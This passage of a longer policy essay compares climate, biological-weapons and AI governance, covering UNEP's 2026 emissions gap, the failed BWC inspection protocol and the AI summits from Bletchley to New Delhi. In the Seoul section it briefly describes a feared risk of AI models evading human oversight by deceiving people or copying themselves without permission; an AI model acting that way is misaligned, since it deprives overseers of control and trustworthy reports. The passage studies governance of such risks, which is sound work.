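Each year, UNEP compares national pledges with what the temperature goals would require. Its 2026 report, published on 21 October, puts global emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. This is slightly below 2024, but Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the uncertainty is too great to show whether emissions are rising or falling. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that.

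The next table gives the report's main comparison, taken from UNEP's summary as reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair (*UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). All cuts are measured from 2025 levels.

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries' new pledges, if they carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed for the lowest path back to 1.5°C still available | 18% | 45% |

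In the third row, warming reaches 1.7 to 1.8°C and then returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success. UNEP no longer considers it possible to keep warming to 1.5°C throughout. The return also depends on removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and nobody knows whether that is feasible. The middle row is a central estimate from models whose cuts for 2035 range from 9 to 51%, so the pledges fall at the weak end of that range.

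Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Full delivery of the latest pledges would lower this only to 2.6°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C under full pledges and estimated that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel 0.1°C of progress. Only about two-thirds of countries have submitted a new pledge, although submitting one is among the agreement's few binding duties and the deadline passed in February 2025.

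There has been real progress, much of it from falling costs. UNEP reports that solar and wind power have grown faster since the Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, and that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than people expected ten years ago. Even so, over the past decade 63 countries together cut their emissions by 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

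The longest COP in history ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026 without agreement on its main political text, the "Antalya pact". According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the Union, which they say threatened to walk out. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises of money. They write for the Third World Network, which generally takes the developing countries' side. The parties also failed to agree on changing how the COP makes decisions, an item that is on next year's agenda.

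## The failed attempt to add inspections to the biological weapons ban, 1979 to 2026

The Paris Agreement requires its parties to report their emissions and let experts review the figures. The Biological Weapons Convention bans far more but requires neither. Its negotiators left out inspections in 1971, and American officials accepted this largely because they thought the weapons were of questionable use. The Soviet Union then broke the treaty by building the largest biological weapons programme in history, and since 1991 other governments have tried and failed to add checks.

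### A secret programme under a binding ban

Soviet leaders decided to build their biological weapons programme at about the time Nixon closed the American one (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). They hoped to exploit new techniques for altering genes. From the mid-1970s much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an agency that passed as a civilian drug maker. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the civilian network at nearly 50 institutes and factories, plus five military sites. Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, counts more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan in his memoir, *Biohazard*.

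In the late 1960s the United States ran a covert campaign that falsely implied it had a hidden biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports their view that the campaign may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never ended their programme. Without inspections, the United States had no easy way to prove otherwise.

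### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. The first report to reach the West appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). American analysts then rechecked satellite images from the spring and noticed signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city.

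The convention gave the United States no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council. Washington accused Moscow publicly throughout the 1980s, and Moscow refused to let investigators into the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, told a Senate hearing in 1989 that he found their account plausible.

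Meselson finally reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak without the confiscated records and published their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They began with a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families, and accepted anthrax as the cause in 65 cases. They asked relatives where the victims had spent their days, read names on gravestones and studied pathologists' notes. They could place 66 patients, living and dead, on a map, and 60 of them were in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

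Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on Monday 2 April. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes near the compound that began that day, and the first people fell ill on 4 April. Weather records showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, and it seldom did so again that month. People involved in the Soviet programme later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter on an exhaust vent.

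Even this study did not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount compatible with defensive research. American analysts thought the release must have involved pounds of anthrax, which pointed to a weapons factory. The convention allows parties to hold dangerous agents for protective purposes, so whether the Soviet Union had broken it depended on how much anthrax the compound held and why. Outsiders could not check either of these.

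### Russia's admission in 1992

The most important evidence came from inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents Soviet files on what followed. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that exchanging information would contradict all earlier denials, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. After the American and British ambassadors protested in May, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

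Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true, and in May he said publicly that military work had caused the outbreak. That September Russia told Britain and the United States that it had ended offensive research, according to a State Department statement archived by FAS. The three governments agreed to arrange visits to one another's sites. By 1999, British and American officials had visited only four Russian facilities under this agreement, all between October 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1999). They never gained access to the Defence Ministry's laboratories.

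The admission did not last either. In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, denied that Compound 19 had caused the outbreak. He said his computer analysis favoured sabotage intended to discredit the institute.

### From VEREX to the chair's text

Governments began work on a general system of checks in September 1991, before Yeltsin's admission. The parties to the convention hold a review conference roughly every five years, and that year's conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, and examined 21 possible measures. Governments could do some of these from a distance, such as surveying published research or studying satellite images. Others required people on site to interview staff, audit records, take samples or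 stay permanently.

VEREX reported in September 1993 that no single measure would be enough, but that some would help, especially in combination. A satellite image can reveal a large and heavily guarded plant, for example, but someone has to go inside to find out what it makes. Biological weapons are harder to check for than chemical ones. A useful chemical arsenal runs to thousands of tons, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a small sample in days or weeks, using the same equipment that makes vaccines.

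VEREX was close to a shared assessment body, although it assessed possible remedies rather than the danger itself. Its report led to a special conference in September 1994, which created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to negotiate measures for a legally binding instrument. The conference's decision recognised that "effective verification could reinforce the Convention" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The negotiators had a model in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and provided for declarations and routine inspections of industry.

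The Ad Hoc Group first met in January 1995, again with Tóth in the chair. From 1997 its members worked on a draft full of rival wordings in brackets. On 30 March 2001 Tóth offered a compromise text of about 200 pages, hoping governments could finish negotiating before the review conference due that November.

Tóth's text would have required each party to declare every year the sites most relevant to making biological weapons. These included important biodefence laboratories (which work on protection against biological attack), laboratories with the highest containment level, and certain vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have sent small teams to randomly chosen declared sites for about two days, with two weeks' notice. The host country would have controlled what the visitors saw. If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, other parties could have asked for an explanation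 and, if necessary, a further visit. A party that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation, including at an undeclared site, but investigating a facility would have needed the support of a majority on the organisation's council.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would make it acceptable. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a government with a secret programme would leave its sites out of its declaration, and one that hid the work in an ordinary vaccine plant could clean up before visitors arrived. American officials worried that a visit that found nothing would then give false reassurance.

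Mahley also argued that the protocol would put honest countries' secrets at risk. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and biodefence programme, so it would have had a lot to declare. Visitors might learn companies' trade secrets, or find out from a biodefence laboratory which attacks American forces were least prepared for.

Supporters replied that nobody expected the protocol to catch every violator. They argued that it would make cheating riskier and harder, because a government would have to keep a secret programme consistent with its yearly declarations. As in the earlier two-state example, a large enough penalty can deter cheating even if inspectors miss most of it. The visits to Soviet sites in January 1991 offer some support for this view, since the experts learned enough to become more suspicious even though their hosts were hiding a programme. But those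 experts already knew what to look for from Pasechnik's account, an advantage that random visitors would usually lack. The size of the penalty was also in doubt, because punishing a great power would still have depended on the Security Council.

Supporters answered the secrecy objection by pointing out that the host would control access during visits. American chemical companies already accepted more intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Britain had run practice inspections at its drug plants and reported that staff could protect commercial secrets. The two American objections also conflicted, because each safeguard for companies made it harder for visitors to find anything. American negotiators and the American drug industry had asked for many of these safeguards.

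The rejection also left the United States without a possible way to test its suspicions about Russia. Arms Control Wonk's *1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* noted in 2005 that the Americans were accusing Russia of keeping an offensive programme after blocking a protocol that might have shown whether Russia had one.

The outcome fits the explanation that states agree when limits burden them little. The 1971 text required almost nothing new of the United States. The inspections proposed in 2001 would have covered a large American industry and a growing biodefence programme, and the Bush administration expected them to add little security. Most of the other governments that had spoken wanted to finish the talks on the basis of Tóth's text, although China, Iran and several others disliked parts of it. The supporters of the Kyoto Protocol went ahead without the United States that year,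 but the Ad Hoc Group's members did not, because an inspection system that left out the largest biotechnology industry had little appeal.

### The anthrax letters

From 18 September 2001, less than eight weeks after Mahley's speech, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The American government had just blocked the text, and a biological attack on its own country did not change its position, which suggests that the talks had lacked more than a focal crisis. On the last day of the review conference, in December, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the other parties suspended the conference for a year to avoid a complete collapse.

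Supporters of the protocol could see the 2001 anthrax letters as evidence of how dangerous biological weapons were, while American officials could answer that inspecting governments would do little to stop a lone attacker. Congress voted large sums for vaccines, drugs and biodefence laboratories. The FBI later blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial.

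### The working group and the American AI proposal

For the next two decades the parties met regularly to discuss the convention but did not negotiate additions to it. In 2022 Russia became the first state to use the convention's complaints procedure, accusing the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for a Security Council investigation, and the proposal failed. That December the review conference agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, and verification is one of its seven subjects.

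In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly announced that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the parties to use the political opening instead of dwelling on the details. The article, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, contrasts the speech with decades of lukewarm American statements on binding verification and adds that Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant".

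The American government published no plan with the speech and submitted no paper explaining the idea to the working group's meeting that December. Instead, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a long-time observer of the talks who had doubted the proposal from the start, describes the event. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete the information reports they already exchange, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph without connecting it to AI.

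An AI system might still be useful for the tasks that VEREX said governments could do from a distance, such as comparing declarations with published research and satellite images. It would not settle the 2001 dispute over who may enter a laboratory, and it would have little to analyse if a government declared nothing about a laboratory and let nobody in. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that the proposal cannot create a verification regime to which the parties have not agreed.

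The working group failed to agree on its report in December 2025. The parties' annual meeting then opened and closed on the same day because Russia objected to its procedures, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The draft report would set up one body to review scientific advances and another to promote peaceful cooperation. On verification, it would only create another working group to develop measures, possibly including legally binding ones.

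*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the United States raised questions even about the term "legally-binding" at the August 2026 session, eleven months after Trump's speech. Russia and Iran had objected to other parts of the draft. By the end of the session delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, but no part binds them unless the group adopts the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

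The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. An agreed report would go to the next review conference, in 2027. In case the group can't agree on one, some delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice, because it would cover investigations of alleged use.

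## The AI summits, 2023 to February 2026

The AI talks began without a treaty to strengthen or a UN agency to run them. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. Each later host has set its own agenda, and no permanent secretariat has carried promises over from one summit to the next.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On 1 November, all 28 countries attending and the European Union agreed to a declaration. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later.

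*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that humans might fail to control.

The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on these risks. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, which led to the International AI Safety Report. They also agreed to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries" and accepted that their approaches might differ, so no government promised a particular rule. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, but appointed nobody to check on the developers or the governments.

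The next day, in a smaller meeting, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with the heads of companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they recognised the importance of working together. No Chinese official or company appears on the list of participants.

Four of the developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Because the promise was voluntary, the institute could not require the companies to provide it.

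### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced two government texts, both reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The first, the Seoul Declaration, came from the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, the same group that had discussed testing at Bletchley. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and supported cooperation between national AI safety institutes.

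Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed on the second text a day later, which was more specific than anything from Bletchley. They described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help a non-state group make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

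The summits came closest to a specific limit when ministers promised to try to draft proposals for thresholds, but they did not name anyone to write the proposals. If governments had agreed on thresholds, a later treaty could have required states to stop companies from crossing them.

China signed neither text. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, were also not on the ministers' list, while Mexico was a new signatory. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future and later signed in Paris. China's reasons for not signing at Seoul are unclear. The leaders' group consisted of the United States and its allies and partners, and China had been outside that group at Bletchley too.

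### What the companies promised

The Seoul summit's most detailed promises came from companies. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text and lists the 16 original signatories. The signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China.

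Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models and to set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. It would also explain how it planned to keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds. Each also agreed to publish, before the French summit, a safety framework showing how it was meeting these commitments.

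On paper this is stronger than anything the governments promised, because it includes a duty to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. It would take advice from its home government "as appropriate". It had to explain how outsiders took part in assessing its models, "if at all", but could withhold sensitive commercial information. Neither the British nor the South Korean government took on checking whether companies complied.

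Outside groups did some of the tracking. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, mentions a tracker that campaigners released after the 10 February 2025 deadline. METR, an American organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the published frameworks.

### How many companies kept their word

Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed in December 2025 that 12 of them had published a frontier safety framework, including ten of the original 16 signatories. Six had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.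 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing to honour the commitment.

The Seoul pledge could account for at most nine of the 12 frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before the summit. Over half of the 12 companies announced their frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The pledge's deadline fell in February of that year, so it probably had some effect.

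Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the promise to keep. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in each of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

The low scores came largely from vague wording. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause in development. Several measured their risk against their competitors', so they could all lower their standards together without breaking their frameworks. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

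These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company might behave better or worse than its document suggests. The standard is also demanding for a young industry, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, scored the companies against a risk management model that its own staff helped devise. Even so, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company combining the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The companies had therefore left out many commitments that at least one competitor thought practical.

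Nobody can yet say how far companies follow their frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments are still limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standard external audit exists. The report cites a study that found AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments better than others. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft, according to the 2025 edition.

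### The network of safety institutes

At Seoul the ten leaders and the European Union also stated their "shared ambition to develop an international network" of government bodies that study AI safety. The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Neither China nor India, which would host the fourth summit, was a member.

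The members called themselves technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks of advanced AI. They planned to share research, run joint tests, interpret test results in similar ways and bring in other countries. The statement gave the network no power to make a company submit a model, and the network was mostly a way for experts to compare methods.

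Early in 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and later that year its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which uses the word "safety" only when giving the old name.

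The change affected the network's stated purpose more than its daily work. Testing had been one of its four priorities from the start, and the members still meet and publish advice on good practice, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. But in 2024 they tested models to reduce harm, whereas the 2025 announcement presents measurement as a way to build public trust so that more people will use AI. Experts can do the same tests for either purpose, but a government that wants to promote AI has less reason to ask what should happen when a model fails one.

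### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. France had dropped "Safety" from the title, calling it the AI Action Summit. People from more than 100 countries attended. The Élysée, the French president's office, issued the main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). About 60 governments and international bodies signed it, including China, India and the European Union.

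The signatories said they had "launched concrete actions to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides", in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They wrote mostly about access to AI, open models, jobs and energy use. On safety, they commended the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not set the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had hoped to propose by then, or ask anyone to continue that work.

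The statement created no legal duties and did not provide for anyone to check what the signatories did. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that officials in Brussels were already treating it as non-binding six days before the summit opened. The clearest results were financial. Supporters launched a foundation called Current AI with an initial $400 million to pay for AI in the public interest, and President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

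The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A British government spokesman said the text gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address the harder national security questions. Strengthening the text on these points might have won Britain's signature, but would have made it even less acceptable to Washington.

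### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Its declaration drew the widest support of any so far. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists endorsements from 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include China, Russia and Iran, as well as the United States and Britain, which had not signed the previous summit's declaration. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list.

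The declaration covers seven topics, including access to computing resources, skills, science and energy. Each topic has a charter, a platform or a set of principles, most of which the signatories only "take note" of. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. On security, the signatories recognise "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policies that allow innovation. The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear.

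The companies also made a new pledge. telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with four Indian developers. In what Fortune (2026) calls safety commitments, the signatories agreed to publish anonymous summaries of how people use their AI systems and to test how well the systems work in different languages and cultural settings. Both could be useful, but neither would require a company to hold back a dangerous model.

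The table compares the governments' texts. Its country totals exclude the European Union and other international bodies, except the Paris figure, which covers all signatories.

| Text | Countries | United States | Britain | China | Main promise about dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Study the risks together and write national policies |
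| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Support safety institutes and links between them |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Try to propose thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Refused | Signed | Note the earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Recognise that security is important |

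The Bletchley and New Delhi summit texts are the only ones that both the United States and China signed. The Bletchley text named a catastrophic danger but included almost no specific promises about it, and the New Delhi text did not name the danger. China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, the only text that set a task that might have led to a limit.

### Why the agenda widened, and what critics think it cost

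The change in subject was gradual. Even the Bletchley signatories had promised to help bridge the gap between countries with and without digital technology, and the Seoul leaders put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The Carnegie Endowment describes a shift in focus from existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, to AI's real-world effects at the New Delhi summit.

The organisers wanted more countries to have a say and wanted the summits to discuss what those countries cared about. Before the Paris summit, a working group of 29 states, along with international organisations, companies and campaign groups, met for seven months. According to Asians in Tech's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group's French and Indian chairs said they had taken a "broad lens", from technical standards to public policies, to find points of consensus.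 At New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the companies' pledges helped to build "a Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

International AI initiatives needed broader participation. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only the seven rich industrial countries of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important ones, while about a hundred countries had joined none. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay by a legal scholar in Singapore who had worked on the UN report, cites these figures.

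Chesterman nevertheless criticizes the direction the summits took. He describes the change from safety to "action" as "whiplash", and reports that many attendees of the Paris summit found it more like a trade show for AI than a forum for managing it. He thinks the world lacks red lines more than anything else, especially against AI that people could not control or contain. On this view, the summits lost the clear subject that the ozone talks had, where every delegate knew that the dispute was about CFCs. By the New Delhi summit, governments were discussing skills, energy, science and the spread of AI, and a government could endorse the whole declaration without taking any position on the most dangerous models.

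The summits did not have to let the work on thresholds lapse in order to take up the concerns of poorer countries. The organisers can argue that a treaty on frontier AI needs the consent of countries that do not build it. Poorer countries did help shape the ozone regime, and India and China joined only after the richer parties had promised to pay the extra cost. But the ozone negotiators kept their limits on CFCs while they added this funding.

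The damage done by the wider agenda is harder to judge. By February 2025 the Trump administration had taken office, and Vance's speech suggests that it would have refused a text about safety limits whatever else was on the agenda. But the agenda had begun to widen before the American election. On 21 May 2024, when President Biden was in office and a day before the United States agreed to the ministers' statement, the Seoul leaders were already looking forward to the "AI Action Summit". The wider agenda may have made the lapse easier to overlook.

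### The Council of Europe's convention

While the summits produced declarations, the Council of Europe finished the only binding text, the framework convention on AI described earlier. The Council's member states adopted it on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. Canada and Japan signed it on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit closed.

The convention requires parties to ensure that people whose human rights an AI system has significantly affected can complain, obtain a remedy and get enough information to do both. Parties must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention comes closest to setting a limit on AI where it requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with those values, but each party decides for itself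 whether to impose one.

These duties, with the exemptions for defence, national security and research, leave out most of what the Bletchley signatories feared. The convention might help someone unfairly refused a benefit by an automated system. It would do much less about an AI system that helped someone design a weapon, and governments would not have to apply it to models their own security services use.

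The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The European Parliament had earlier consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Union's ratification shows that the convention may add little. In a declaration recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database, the Union said it would apply the convention's duties to companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed in 2024. The declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union and does not mention companies that only train them.

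By late October 2026 only the Union had ratified the convention, which was not yet in force. France, Germany and Italy have not signed individually, since the Union signed the treaty itself. Fifteen of the Council's members have signed, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The treaty needs five ratifications, so three from that group and one more from any signatory would bring it into force about three months later.

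### Whether voluntary meetings are how regimes begin

Many supporters of the summits never expected a treaty so soon. *From Turing to Tomorrow* presents Bletchley as the start of building consensus step by step. The law firm Freshfields thought the Seoul texts would help prepare for the next summit. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, called the companies' commitments an important step towards an international regime, but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

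Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, argues from the history of arms control that communities of experts have sometimes turned a worrying new technology into a subject for international rules, and that small, informal groups of like-minded states have settled norms that a wider group later accepted. The ten countries that led at Seoul could be such a group. Chesterman objects that these developments take time, which people may not have with AI.

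The older regimes give the summits' defenders some support. The 1977 World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer contained no limits, and the Vienna Convention did not follow until eight years later. The AI summits went from Bletchley to New Delhi in a little over two years. A small group of like-minded governments also kept the ozone talks going for years before the largest producers agreed.

Part of the Seoul pledge has become law. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they breach their own framework. Stelling and colleagues, who describe both laws, note that it is still unclear what counts as a breach. These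 rules are domestic and regional, so they put no duty on other states, but they suggest that a voluntary pledge can give lawmakers something definite to require.

The defenders' case is weaker when it comes to the governments' own promises. The Paris and New Delhi texts do not mention the thresholds planned at Seoul, although each summit should have taken up the last one's unfinished work if they were building a regime step by step. The ozone negotiators failed to agree on limits at Vienna, but they left with a resolution authorising UNEP to open talks on a protocol. None of the four AI summits has given anyone a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

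## Scientific panels on AI, 2023 to 2026

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, but gave nobody a mandate to negotiate. In 2025 the United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. These are AI's closest equivalents to the assessments that informed the ozone and climate talks. The United States, whose companies lead the field, now supports neither the report nor the panel.

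### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, provide its staff. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was produced. A team of more than 30 wrote the text, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior scientists, companies, campaign groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 governments and international organisations had nominated the panel's members. Australia's nominee was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian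 government's page on the report.

The advisers whom governments nominated to the International AI Safety Report could offer only technical comments, and the writers decided which to accept. Yoshua Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the text, and no government approved it. A government that nominates an adviser is therefore free to ignore the report, whereas governments approve each line of the IPCC's summary.

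China, India, Britain and the European Union nominated advisers for the second edition. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

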